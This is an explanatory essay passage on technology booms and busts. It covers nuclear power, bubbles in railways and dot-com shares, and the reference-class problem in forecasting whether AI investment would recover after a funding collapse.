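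### Nuclear power's partial renaissance

American electricity companies ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and then none for three decades. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1974. Orders had already almost stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which people often blame for the decline. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year before the oil shock of 1973 but grew far more slowly afterwards, so companies needed fewer new plants. High interest rates and long delays then made the unfinished plants much more expensive. Stricter safety rules caused some of the delays, so it is hard to separate the politics from the economics.

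Builders started work on more than 40 reactors worldwide in 1976 but only a few a year in the 1990s. But nuclear output kept rising, because companies finished projects already under way and ran their plants for more hours a year. Someone who looked only at output would have missed the collapse in construction for at least two decades.

In the 2000s the industry announced a "nuclear renaissance". Gas had become expensive, governments were worried about climate change, and a 2005 US law offered loan guarantees and tax credits. Within a few years, American companies had applied for licences to build more than two dozen reactors. They completed two. These opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. In South Carolina, companies spent about $9 billion on another two and abandoned them in 2017.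 European projects also ran late. A Finnish reactor due in 2009 began regular operation in 2023, and a French one took 17 years instead of five.

The American nuclear revival was in trouble before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which is often blamed for stalling nuclear power's recovery. Shale drilling had made gas plentiful, and the average US gas price fell by more than half between 2008 and 2009. Gas plants were also cheaper and much quicker to build than nuclear plants. Fukushima was decisive in Germany, which had decided in 2010 to run its reactors for about 12 years longer than planned and then reversed the decision within months of the accident. Its last reactors closed in 2023.

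The renaissance did happen in China, which went from 11 working reactors in 2008 to 57 at the end of 2024. State-owned companies built similar designs one after another, with cheap credit and crews that moved from site to site. Mostly because of China, world nuclear output passed its 2006 peak in 2024, a recovery that took 18 years. But other sources of electricity had grown much faster, so nuclear power's share fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to 9%.

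Nuclear power's present revival looks stronger in funding than in construction. Worldwide investment rose by almost half between 2020 and 2023, to more than $60 billion a year. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the electricity from a reopened reactor at Three Mile Island, and in October 2025 the US government announced a plan for $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors. Construction began on only nine reactors in 2024, six of them in China and none in the United States or western Europe. More than 20 countries have promised to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Even if no old reactor closes, tripling capacity requires about 30 gigawatts of new reactors a year, roughly three times the capacity started in 2024.

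### Why the cycles have different shapes

These histories followed different paths. Superconductor research rose for about four years and then declined for more than 15. Hydrogen cars had several short waves, and nuclear construction fell steeply but returned in one large country. To explain such differences, Van Lente and colleagues compared superconductors, gene therapy and internet telephony, which differ in the kind of technology and the setting where people would use it. They concluded that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels affect one another.

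Hopes for superconductors range from particular products, such as power cables, to a more general belief that the materials will be useful for something, to society's broad hopes for clean energy. When the power industry found the materials too expensive, researchers fell back on very strong magnets for laboratories. Molodyk and Larbalestier call this a scientifically exciting but limited market. That market preserved the skills until fusion companies wanted them. Hydrogen cars had no similar market to fall back on, because a car that few people can refuel is of little use even to enthusiasts.

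The setting also affects how quickly a field can try again. A company selling internet calls can replace poor software in weeks and use an existing network. A builder whose reactor project goes badly may wait ten years for another chance, and by then many of the experienced workers will have retired. It is therefore plausible that slow, expensive technologies have longer slumps, but the three cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

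### Sorting the obstacles

| Field | What people expected | What happened | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors, worldwide | $45 billion market by 2020 | $5.7 billion | Scientific until usable tape existed, then economic |
| Hydrogen cars, Japan | 40,000 on the road by 2020 | About a tenth of that | A better rival: battery cars |
| Nuclear power, United States | More than two dozen new reactors | Two | Economic, made worse by a cheaper rival |
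| Nuclear power, Germany | About 12 more years per reactor | All closed by 2023 | Political |

One way to test whether an obstacle is the main one is to imagine removing it. The Office of Technology Assessment did this for magnetic trains, arguing that even a room-temperature superconductor would hardly improve their prospects in the United States, because most of the cost is in land and track. The same test suggests that a cheaper fuel cell would not have saved the hydrogen car, because drivers would still have faced expensive fuel and too few stations. Cheaper superconducting tape, however, probably would bring superconductors into the power industry.

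The labels in the table overlap. Superconducting tape is expensive because growing perfect crystals in a vacuum is slow, so its economic obstacle is partly an unsolved technical one. Western reactors are expensive partly because of rules that voters wanted, which makes that obstacle partly political.

Still, the type of obstacle affects what a forecaster should watch. Once research removes a scientific obstacle, the solution stays available. A government can lift a political obstacle quickly, as Japan did when it began restarting its reactors in 2015, but a later government can bring it back. A better competing technology is the hardest obstacle to overcome because it keeps improving. Fuel cells have become much cheaper since the 1990s and might well have beaten the batteries of 2005, but batteries have improved since then too.

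## Does a crash in technology shares stop the technology?

Use of a technology can keep growing for years even when its share prices collapse. Shareholders in the early solar companies lost nearly everything while the world kept installing more panels. In the 1840s, British railway shares lost two-thirds of their value and the railway network more than doubled. But funding usually falls after a crash, sometimes after a delay. A crash may also have helped to hold back electric lighting in Britain.

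### Technologies that never had a bubble

Most writing about bubbles covers only the famous ones. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), the business professors Goldfarb and Kirsch compare this to studying the diets of champion racehorses. If every champion ate mostly oats, that would be no reason to feed a horse oats, because the horses that finished last may have eaten them too. To avoid this problem, they studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, using lists that economists had compiled to study long waves of growth. Those lists included innovations that mattered to the economy, whether or not anyone had lost money on their shares.

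For each technology, Goldfarb and Kirsch looked for a sharp rise and fall in share prices within seven years and read old newspapers to learn what investors had believed. Share prices were sometimes hard to find, so they pieced together an index of telephone shares from the Boston papers. They also allowed for some shares always swinging more than others. By their measure, radio had a large boom and bust, and the telephone and television had smaller ones. Lasers, polyester and insulin had none, although insulin transformed the treatment of diabetic children.

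They think four conditions make a bubble more likely:

- **Uncertainty about who will profit.** In the early 1920s, department stores ran radio stations to attract shoppers, and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) broadcast programmes to sell its radio sets. Nobody knew whether the money would be in stations, sets or transmitters.
- **Companies devoted to the one technology.** Investors can't bid up a technology if the only firms that make it are large ones with many other products.
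- **A story that many investors share.** After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 airline and aircraft companies sold shares to the public.
- **Novice investors.** In 1922 a woman who had heard a radio in a department store asked the New York Tribune to name a stock that would make money.

Goldfarb and Kirsch then applied these conditions to 30 newer technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery. Testing the theory on new cases is good practice, but it can't fix the fact that two of the four causes are partly true by definition. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if many novices were buying and a recognisable story was circulating. They also knew how each technology had turned out when they judged how uncertain its prospects had been. Television met many of the conditions, yet its shares hardly fell. Kirsch told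 Federal News Network that investors had probably learned from radio.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* examined the shares of companies that brought out 51 major innovations between 1825 and 2000, and found bubbles in 73% of cases. The bubbles were larger for more radical innovations and for those that attracted more public attention. Companies typically sold new shares during the bubble, and they raised more money when the bubble was larger. Shareholders who held on from the beginning of the bubble to the end still did better than expected.

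Both samples include only innovations that became important, so they cannot show how often a crash stops a technology. This survivorship bias may make crashes look less harmful than they are.

### Brush's lamps in Cleveland and London

One of their cases comes close to an experiment, because investors in two cities could back the same invention. Charles Brush made arc lamps, which give off a bright white light as current jumps between two carbon rods. On 29 April 1879 he lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve of them. Newspapers covered the event widely, and people began to speak of electric light as inevitable. But Cleveland had no stock exchange until 1900, and no bubble formed there. Brush raised money from rich local businessmen, most of whom meant to keep their shares and live off the returns.

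In Britain, the Anglo-American Brush company sold regional rights to smaller companies known as "little Brushes". The London Stock Exchange would list almost anything that investors wanted to trade, and it gave them up to two weeks to pay, so people could bet on shares they couldn't afford. In the first five months of 1882, new British electrical companies registered with permission to raise £9 million. In mid-May, the Anglo-American company lost £600,000 in market value over three days.

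Parliament then passed the restrictive Electric Lighting Act in August 1882 (Goldfarb and Kirsch give the date as 1885), with the support of the gas companies. The act let local authorities buy out a lighting company after 21 years for little more than the value of its equipment, which gave investors little reason to build. Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888. Much of London still lacked electric light well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York already had it, and British engineers missed years of practice with the new technology.

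It is harder to say how much of this the crash caused. By Goldfarb and Kirsch's own account, the original plan gave companies only seven years, and Parliament raised this to 21 in August under pressure from business, so on that point the law became more favourable to companies after the crash. British cities also had cheap gas, which would have been a strong competitor to electric light even without the crash. The crash probably did make it harder for honest companies to raise money, and losses on that scale can't have won the industry much support in Parliament. But the evidence that the crash shaped the law, and that the law then held back electric lighting, is weaker than the story suggests.

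### How often a boom ends in a crash

Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for his work on share prices, doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) tested his view on American industries from 1928 to 2012. It defined a run-up as a two-year period in which an industry's shares returned at least 100% and beat the wider market by at least 100 percentage points. The shares also had to have returned at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries recovering from a slump. A crash was a fall of at least 40% from a high point within the next two years.

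Of the 40 run-ups they found in the American data, 21 ended in a crash. In other countries, 53 of 107 did between 1987 and 2012. The combined total is 74 of 147, almost exactly half. In the American data, the chance of a crash rose steeply with the size of the run-up.

| Return above the market over two years | Chance of a crash within the next two years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

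An investor could not easily have made money from this. The 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42% in the two years after the run-up, but the other 19 gained 46%, and the average for all 40 was zero. The market as a whole also returned zero over the same periods. So Fama was right that a steep rise does not predict unusually low average returns, though it does predict a high risk of a crash. Investors who sold too early also missed further gains. Even in the industries that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked, about six months after the run-up first met the definition.

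Software companies' shares met the definition three times, and a forecast of a crash would have been right once. After meeting it in August 1978, they gained another 128% in two years. After meeting it again in October 1992, they gained 42%. After the third time, in March 1999, they rose another 59% in eleven months and then fell by 60%.

The half-and-half result is less solid than it would be with 147 independent cases, because many of the cases overlap. The 21 American crashes fall into about eight periods, with five of them in 1999 and 2000, and many of the foreign ones were part of the same worldwide booms. Greenwood and colleagues allow for some of this overlap in their statistics. The list also includes tobacco, restaurants and steel, so the result is not a base rate for new technologies in particular. The two-year limit also leaves out slow declines and later crashes.

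Whole stock markets behave differently. William Goetzmann studied 42 national markets from 1900 to 2014, as described in PBS's *With market bubbles, what goes up doesn't always come down*. After a market had at least doubled within three years, a crash wiped out the gain only about 10% of the time. National markets contain many industries, so gains in some partly offset losses in others, and losing the whole gain requires a fall of more than 40%.

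These rates are all for crashes. To estimate a hazard rate for winters from them, a forecaster would also need to know how often a crash leads to a deep fall in funding and research, which none of these studies measured.

### Calling a bubble before it bursts

Fama defines a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable fall. By that standard, someone who calls a bubble has to be able to say roughly when it will end. In December 1996 the economist Robert Shiller warned that American shares were too expensive. They then doubled before they fell, so someone who had sold on his advice would have waited years to be proved right.

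Goldfarb accepts that nobody can be sure of a bubble until afterwards, and his own record shows the difficulty. In *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, published in Maryland Today when the book came out in 2019, he called Bitcoin "another burst bubble" and said that Tesla was probably overvalued. Bitcoin cost less than $4,000 at the time and passed $100,000 in December 2024. Tesla's shares rose more than tenfold in under three years. Neither rise proves him wrong, because an overpriced asset can become more overpriced, which makes it hard to disprove a claim that something is a bubble.

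Greenwood and colleagues found signs that partly distinguish run-ups that ended in crashes from those that did not. In the run-ups that crashed, prices tended to swing more and more, rise ever faster, and rise most for the newest companies. Companies in those industries had also been selling more new shares. Sales growth did not distinguish the two groups in the American data. The signs helped to predict returns as well as crashes, but they could not identify the peak, and with only 40 cases, some may have worked by chance.

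*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* also shows, using a mathematical model, that share prices can crash without investors having been foolish. In the model, a new technology starts out small, so its failure would hurt only its shareholders, who can protect themselves by owning other shares too. They are therefore willing to pay a high price for the chance that it succeeds. If the technology does well and looks likely to spread through the whole economy, its risks affect every company. Investors can no longer avoid those risks by diversifying, so they pay less for shares that carry them. Prices therefore rise on the good news and later fall because the technology is spreading.

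The paper found support for this in American railways from 1830 to 1861 and the internet from 1992 to 2005. Goldfarb and Kirsch object that such models don't explain why crashes are more likely when many novices have been buying. Both accounts could be partly true. But if the model is even partly right, a fall in prices alone is very weak evidence against a technology, since either failure or success could cause it.

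### British railways after 1845

British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845. Each new line needed an act of Parliament, and hundreds of new companies sought permission to build. According to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*, the government authorised around 3,000 miles of line in 1845, about as much as in the previous 15 years combined. Share prices peaked in August 1845, fell sharply that autumn, and reached their low in April 1850.

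| Measure | 1845 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices, with the 1845 peak as 100 | 100 | 34 |
| Miles of railway open | about 2,500 | about 6,000 |
| Passenger journeys in the year | about 30 million | about 70 million |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £3,470 | a little over £2,000 |

Railway construction peaked in 1847, two years after share prices. Railway investment was then about 7% of Britain's GDP and half of all investment in the country. The delay came largely from the way companies sold their shares. According to the website *Railway Mania*, investors put down a deposit, and the company called for the rest in instalments as the work went on. People who had bought shares in 1845 therefore still owed money on them in 1847, when the shares were worth much less. Many had to sell other shares to pay, which pushed prices down further.

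The last row of the table shows that each mile of track earned about 40% less. This was because the new lines competed with older ones or ran through places with less traffic. Shareholders lost money on lines that benefited passengers. Charlotte Brontë, who with her sisters had put most of a small inheritance into railway shares, wrote that the collapse had left very many people almost without their daily bread.

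Investment eventually fell, and by 1851 it was more than two-thirds below its 1847 peak. Companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had authorised. The decline was deep and long enough to count as a winter in railway building, though not in railway travel. The crash was only part of the cause, because most of the profitable routes already had a railway by then.

Railway investment recovered in the 1860s, between 15 and 20 years after the 1847 peak. Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, estimates that real investment in that decade's boom was about as large as in the 1840s, although the economy had grown so much that it mattered less. Investors had done better in an earlier railway boom, in the 1830s. Prices collapsed then too, but building continued, prices recovered, and shareholders ended up beating the market. The second crash, which came within about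 ten years of the first, was a disaster for investors.

### The internet after 2000

In February 2000 the online toy shop eToys was worth $7.7 billion, more than Toys "R" Us, which took in as much money in a day as eToys had in all of 1999. The chief executive of eToys said the company was losing money quickly on purpose, to build its brand. Thirteen months later eToys shut down, with its shares at nine cents.

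The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, stood at 1,005 on the day in August 1995 when the browser company Netscape went public. It peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and had fallen 77%, to 1,185, by 23 September 2002. It dropped slightly further that October. Goldfarb thinks the results of the 1999 Christmas season set off the crash by showing how hard it was to deliver goods at a profit. The index passed its old peak in 2015, but after adjusting for inflation it did not do so until January 2018, nearly 18 years after the peak.

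| Measure | 2000 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq index | 5,132 in March | 1,185 in September 2002 |
| US venture capital investment | about $105 billion | about $20 billion in 2003 |
| US online retail sales | about $28 billion | about $91 billion in 2005 |
| Internet users worldwide | about 400 million | about 1 billion in 2005 |

Venture capital fell by about 80% and, adjusted for inflation, took around 20 years to return to its 2000 level. So the forum reader titotal was right that the dot-com bust would count as a winter under Grunewald's 50% test, at least if applied to American venture capital. Telephone and cable companies also cut their spending on equipment by more than half between 2000 and 2003. They had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and several of the largest went bankrupt.

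Meanwhile, the number of people buying things online kept growing, and internet traffic still roughly doubled every year. The unused cable made this traffic cheap to carry, which helped later video and web services. Doctorow (2023), in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, remembers the years after the crash as a good time to build things in the San Francisco area. Rents and server prices had dropped, the boom had drawn in thousands of people from art schools and other unlikely places and taught them to program, and for a while nobody was pressing them to put growth above everything else.

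He liked what followed, though, and other evidence points against his account. The share of new American undergraduates who planned to study computer science fell by about 70% between 2000 and 2005. A field that loses students for five years will later be short of experienced engineers, even if its customers never noticed a slump. But the web companies of the mid-2000s do not seem to have lacked programmers, so the damage can't have been severe.

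Dot-com companies did less badly than people tend to remember. Goldfarb and Kirsch estimate that founders started about 50,000 of them between 1998 and 2002. In earlier work with the economist David Miller, they found that such firms survived about as often as those in other young industries. Most had never sold shares to the public, so the Nasdaq was a poor guide to how they were doing.

### What carries a crash into a field's budget

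A crash affects a technology mainly by making it harder to raise new money. Companies can't sell shares at a good price. Venture capitalists make most of their profit when a company is sold or lists on the stock market, so they invest less when these exits become harder. That is why American venture capital fell slightly further than the Nasdaq.

Money that companies raised before a crash is safe from it until they spend it. Amazon borrowed almost $700 million from European investors in February 2000, a month before the peak. Its shares later fell by more than 90%, but the loan helped it survive until it made a profit. The British railways could still collect the instalments that shareholders owed on their shares. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* similarly finds that companies raise the most in the largest bubbles. Because this money can delay the harm from a crash,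 the first year afterwards is a bad time to judge how much harm the crash has done.

Money from customers is even safer in a crash. RCA's shares fell 97% during the Great Depression, from $568 in September 1929 to $15 in 1932, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch. The share of American homes with a radio still doubled, from about 40% in 1930 to more than 80% in 1940. Shares in the Bell telephone company lost half their value between March 1883 and the summer of 1884, during a dispute over its patents, but Americans kept installing telephones. In both cases, the product worked and people wanted it. A field with nothing to sell yet has only investors' money, so a crash can stop its work. Clean-technology start-ups that still needed factories in 2009 depended on investors in this way.

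Some people go further and argue that bubbles do good. Janeway, an investor who also teaches at Cambridge, argues in *Productive Bubbles* (2015) that some are essential because they finance ideas that can transform whole markets. Railways and fibre-optic cable support his argument, since both outlasted the companies that paid for them. But nobody can observe how Britain would have fared if investors had built its railways more slowly, with fewer competing lines. Electric lighting also counts against him. Cleveland got its lamps from a few patient businessmen and was better lit than London, which had a bubble.

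A crash in technology shares is a reason to expect less new funding over the next two or three years, especially in a field that depends on venture capital or on selling shares. How much funding falls depends on who else is funding the field and how much cash its companies hold. A crash gives little reason to expect people to stop using a technology they already find useful.

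## Which past cases should a forecaster compare with?

A sharp fall in AI funding would resemble the dot-com bust in some ways and the expert-systems bust or gene therapy's troubles in others. The estimated chance of recovery depends on the comparison, ranging from nearly zero to well over half. This is the reference-class problem, in which one event belongs to many groups of past cases, each with its own base rate. The choice of group can change a forecast more than any later calculation.

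### An old puzzle about probability

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He supposed that living in Madeira harmed nine out of ten English people but helped nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. If John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, both rates apply to him, but the first implies that Madeira would probably harm him and the second that it would probably help him.

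Even if we know both rates, the rate for English people with tuberculosis could be almost anything. Suppose 1,000 English people and 1,000 people with tuberculosis have moved to Madeira, and 50 people belong to both groups. Both of Venn's rates would be correct whether all 50 got better or all 50 got worse. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made the same point more generally in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). He advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, and collecting more cases if a class has too few.

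A small example shows why that advice is hard to follow. In *combining forecasts*, a lesson from a forecasting course, the task was to predict whether the memoir *Will*, then the best-selling nonfiction book on Amazon, would be in the top three a week later. Of the books in the top three in one week, a third were still there the next, based on 15 observations. Books at number one are a narrower class and a closer match, but only one in five of those stayed in the top three, based on five observations. The best-selling book is unlikely to drop out faster than the other two, so the sample is probably too small. One more survivor would have raised the rate from 20% to 40%. The class of all nonfiction books has millions of members, but its rate is close to zero and is almost no help in predicting what a current bestseller will do.

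Technology forecasters face the same trade-off. The narrowest class for AI today might be fields in which a few giant companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year and then halve their budgets, but that class contains no past cases. A class of every industry that ever lost investors would be large, but it would include industries that have little in common with AI, such as restaurants and tobacco.

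It is tempting to blame the problem on the idea that a probability is a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it affects the other main interpretations of probability as well:

- **Classical:** probability is a share of equally possible cases. If the cases are "recovers" and "does not recover", the chance of recovery is a half. If they are "recovers within ten years", "recovers later" and "never recovers", it is two-thirds.
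- **Logical:** probability is how strongly the evidence supports a claim. The answer depends on which evidence is included and the language used to describe it.
- **Propensity:** probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result. Someone has to decide which features of the situation belong to the set-up.
- **Subjective:** probability is a person's degree of belief. If beliefs have to match known frequencies, the problem returns. If they only have to be consistent with each other, the problem disappears, but so does any guidance about what to believe.

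Hájek's own solution is to treat every probability as conditional. John Smith has one chance of dying in Madeira given that he is English, another given that he has tuberculosis, and so on, with no single chance apart from these conditions. This removes the puzzle about which number is the true one. But Hájek concedes that it does not tell anyone which number to act on, which a forecaster needs to know.

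### Would AI funding regain its peak?

A forecaster might ask whether yearly corporate investment in AI, after falling by half adjusted for inflation, would return to its old peak within ten years of that peak. The length of a past recovery depends on whether it is counted from the peak or the low. Venture investment in clean technology took about 13 years to return to its 2008 level, counted from that peak, but only about eight counted from 2013, when it was near its low.

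AI's own history is the obvious first place to look, and it gives several answers.

| AI downturns counted | Recovered within ten years |
|---|---|
| Only the winter of the late 1980s | 0 of 1 |
| The usual two winters | 1 of 2 |
| All five candidate winters | 1 of 5 |
| The same five and the fall of 2021–2023 | 2 of 6 |

Most of these cases are judged by something other than funding. The 1970s winter counts as a recovery because histories usually end it after six years, and the late 1980s winter counts as a failure because conference attendance took about 25 years to recover. Only the 2021–2023 decline is judged by funding, specifically corporate investment, which was back above its peak by 2025. A forecaster who excludes that case because nobody calls it a winter leaves out the closest match on the list. But it is a single recovery that happened in the middle of the generative AI boom,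 so it can't show what would happen after that boom ended.

Gartner's charts offer many more cases. The Economist estimated from them that about four in ten technologies that entered the trough of disillusionment later rose again, meaning they came into wide use. But a technology can enter the trough without losing half its funding, and it can come into wide use without investment regaining its peak. The estimate also has no ten-year limit. AI is a whole field rather than a single product, which is a reason to expect its chance of eventually rising again to be higher than four in ten, but not necessarily its chance of doing so within ten years.

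Science-based fields whose patents declined look more encouraging, with between 50% and 100% of them recovering in Schmoch's sample. But he required only that patenting grow again, which took about ten years in robots and immobilised enzymes. He counts both as successes, though they would probably fail a rule that required full recovery within ten years.

Technologies whose shares crashed seem closest to what investors fear for AI. Figures for investment after the crash exist for two of them. British railway investment and American venture capital both took at least 15 years to regain their peaks. Greenwood and colleagues studied far more share-price booms, but their results don't cover recovery.

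None of these classes quite fits, so a forecaster could instead compare with fields in which yearly funding fell by at least about half. Five such cases with known outcomes are British railways, American solar research, American venture capital after 2000, clean technology, and AI after 2021. Only AI recovered within ten years, though clean technology did within 15. Cell and gene therapy can't be counted yet because it has had too little time to recover from its latest fall.

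| Reference class | Base rate | What had to recover | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own downturns | 0% to 50% | Mostly activity or reputation | Ten years |
| Technologies in Gartner's trough | About 40% | Reputation and use | No limit given |
| Fields with a decline in patents | 50% to 100% | Growth in patents | Several decades |
| Technologies whose shares crashed | 0 of 2 | Investment | Ten years |
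| Fields whose funding halved | 1 of 5 | Funding | Ten years |

The high rates all come from classes that allow more than ten years or require less than a full recovery in funding. Much of the difference between the classes therefore comes from how they define recovery and how long they allow for it. A forecaster still has to decide whether AI is more like the other fields whose funding halved, none of which recovered in time, or more like its own recent past.

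### Winters that nobody named

Lists of technology winters usually start with the episodes that others have called winters. This biases them toward fields that recovered, because the word "winter" suggests that a spring will follow, and writers apply it most readily to those fields. "Emergent computing" was on Gartner's chart in 1995 and then disappeared, but nobody writes about an emergent-computing winter. The field ended, and few people had a reason to write its history.

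People called the 1970s slump in AI a winter only once the field was booming again, because the phrase "AI winter" dates from the 1980s. Researchers warned of the late-1980s winter before it began, and commentators speak of a "crypto winter" while prices are still low. A name given before a slump ends can't depend on how it ends, so such cases are safer to count.

Brief slumps also tend to go unnamed. Hardly anyone calls 2021 to 2023 an AI winter, because investment recovered so soon. Lists of winters therefore omit many of the quickest recoveries and many of the fields that never recovered. These omissions can distort a forecast in opposite directions, as in this invented set of 100 fields that each lost half their funding.

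| What happened | Fields | Later called a winter |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered within ten years | 20 | 4 |
| Recovered after more than ten years | 20 | 20 |
| Never recovered | 60 | 12 |
| All fields | 100 | 36 |

In this example, 40% of all the fields eventually recovered, but 24 of the 36 named winters (67%) ended in recovery. The named winters understate how often fields recover within ten years, giving a rate of 11% when the true rate is 20%. Someone who studied only the named winters would conclude that recovery is likely but slow, when most fields never recovered and half of the recoveries came within ten years.

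A better list would start from records made before anyone knew the outcome, such as old research budgets, trade directories or the technologies on an early Gartner chart. The researcher would then follow every field whose funding fell past a chosen threshold, whatever people later called it. The lists that Goldfarb and Kirsch used to study bubbles would not work here because they leave out the fields that died.

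### The quarrel over the outside view

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that comparing a case with a reference class of similar past cases (the outside view) usually gives more realistic estimates than working from the details of the case itself (the inside view). People, mostly those trying to forecast AI, have disagreed for more than twenty years about how far this advice applies beyond routine projects.

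Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an October 2005 post to a mailing list about future technology, that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought the method needed past cases that were close to independent draws from one population, and that without them people were only making analogies, which they tended to choose after deciding what the answer should be.

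Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, suggested that even an unprecedented event might be compared with all the cases in which someone predicted an event and said nothing else was like it. Researchers could count how often the predicted events happened and measure how long they took. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson must already have had a good idea of what those cases would show. He asked why Hanson shouldn't instead use all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N.

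Hanson (2005), replying to Yudkowsky, agreed that dropping cases because of which way they push the result can bias it, but thought Yudkowsky's standard was far too strict. Kahneman and Lovallo had warned that people treat important decisions as unique even when useful statistics exist. Hanson added that the inside view is so often bad that a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, just as simple linear formulas often beat expert judgement even though the world isn't linear.

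Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). By then the argument was about whether AI might improve itself quickly enough to transform the world. One participant had classed this idea with beliefs in a coming new world, which supposedly had never come true. Hanson had compared it with four earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a comparison, it would be the origin of life and the start of human design. He called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's class with a different one. Whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that it had resembled their class all along.

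His main complaint was that people then announced the outside view and treated any further argument as an excuse. He accepted that stopping there can be sensible for some questions. If a student planned to finish each of the last three assignments ten days early but finished them only a day or two before the deadline, the next one will probably go the same way, and the student's reasons why this time is different deserve little weight. The past assignments resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and similar forces produce them all, which isn't true of four jumps in growth over hundreds of millions of years.

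Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments. He described a scale with outside views at one end, using easily observed features that have proved useful elsewhere, and inside views at the other, relying on more theoretical concepts and longer chains of reasoning. He suggested that when people disagree about which to use, they should compare how reliable and clear each concept has been in the past.

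Freitas-Groff (2023) also replies to the tennis complaint in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He grants that people can always propose rival classes, but some are more plausible than others, and the spread of their rates is informative. Comparing the classes also shows which one a forecaster has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In the funding example, a forecaster can only reach a high chance of recovery within ten years by giving a lot of weight to AI's rebound after 2023 or by using a class that answers an easier question. The two sides can then argue about whether that rebound could happen again, which is more productive than proposing more rival classes.

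Yudkowsky's standard seems right for deciding when to stop looking for evidence, but too strict for deciding whether to look at past cases at all. Railways, solar research and AI differ in who paid, how long projects lasted and what customers wanted. A forecaster can use a base rate from such a mixed group to guard against assuming a quick recovery, but it doesn't justify ignoring what is known about a particular downturn, such as how much cash the main companies have.

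Processor speed is an example of a long record that stopped being a good guide. For decades, the speed at which processors carried out successive steps had risen quickly, so the outside view favoured further increases. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) contrasts this with an inside view based on physics, which pointed to a breakdown around 2005. The rapid rise did stop at about that time, because very small transistors leaked too much current. But the inside view was harder to get right than it looks in hindsight. The industry's technical roadmaps had included warnings about the obstacles, yet their targets for future chip speeds stayed far too high until 2007.

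### Should people stop saying "outside view"?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, once urged people to use the outside view more, but in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) he proposed that they stop using the term. He had heard people use it for extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, trusting a survey of experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. His lists of outside views and inside views both included the same well-known model of AI timelines. He guessed that only about a fifth of the term's uses still involved a reference class.

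Kokotajlo had no objection to most of these methods, but he objected to people using evidence for one to justify another. For example, psychologists had evidence that reference classes could correct over-optimistic plans, but that evidence did not justify lowering an estimate because an idea sounded weird. He wanted people to name the method they were using. He also distinguished reference classes from analogies, which have fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that standard, most comparisons between AI today and AI in the 1980s are analogies.

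One reviewer of the essay replied that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism", and that this is no reason to give them up. The reviewer thought asking people what they meant would be enough, and reported that the slogan "taboo the outside view" had tended to make conversations worse. Another reviewer still found the two terms useful for separating arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his original proposal, because others had told him the slogan helped. He suggested a poll might settle the matter. The milder advice is enough for funding forecasts if anyone who cites the outside view also says which cases they counted and what happened in each.

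### Choosing the class before the answer

The simplest way to guard against picking a favourite class is to write down the rules before counting. For the funding question, a forecaster might include every field in a named database whose yearly investment, after inflation, fell by at least half from a peak between 1970 and 2010. The forecaster would also specify which edition of the data to use, define recovery as a return to that peak, and allow ten years from the peak. Ending in 2010 gives every field the full ten years to recover.

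Fixing the rules for choosing cases in advance works best when the forecaster doesn't already know the results. Anyone who writes about technology booms knows how the railways and the dot-com companies ended, and can write rules that happen to include or exclude them. One remedy is for someone with no stake in the answer to write the rules, and for someone else to collect the cases. Even then, rules fixed in advance stop people from adjusting the set of cases to suit the answer, but the cases can still be irrelevant.

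### Averaging several classes

Forecasters who can't decide on one reference class can use several, as *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) recommends. Research on forecasting in general gives this idea some support. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed that research and concluded that combining forecasts can substantially improve accuracy, and that simple methods of combining them often work reasonably well compared with complicated ones.

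In the funding example, the four original classes might give 33% for AI's own downturns (two of six), 40% for Gartner's trough, 75% for patents (the middle of the range) and 0% for share crashes. The plain average is 37%, but the Gartner and patent rates have no ten-year limit. If half of Gartner's recoveries and a fifth of those in patents came within ten years, which are both guesses, the two rates fall to 20% and 15%, and the average to 17%. Giving AI's own history double weight then raises the average only to 20%. So matching every class to the question matters much more here than the choice of weights.

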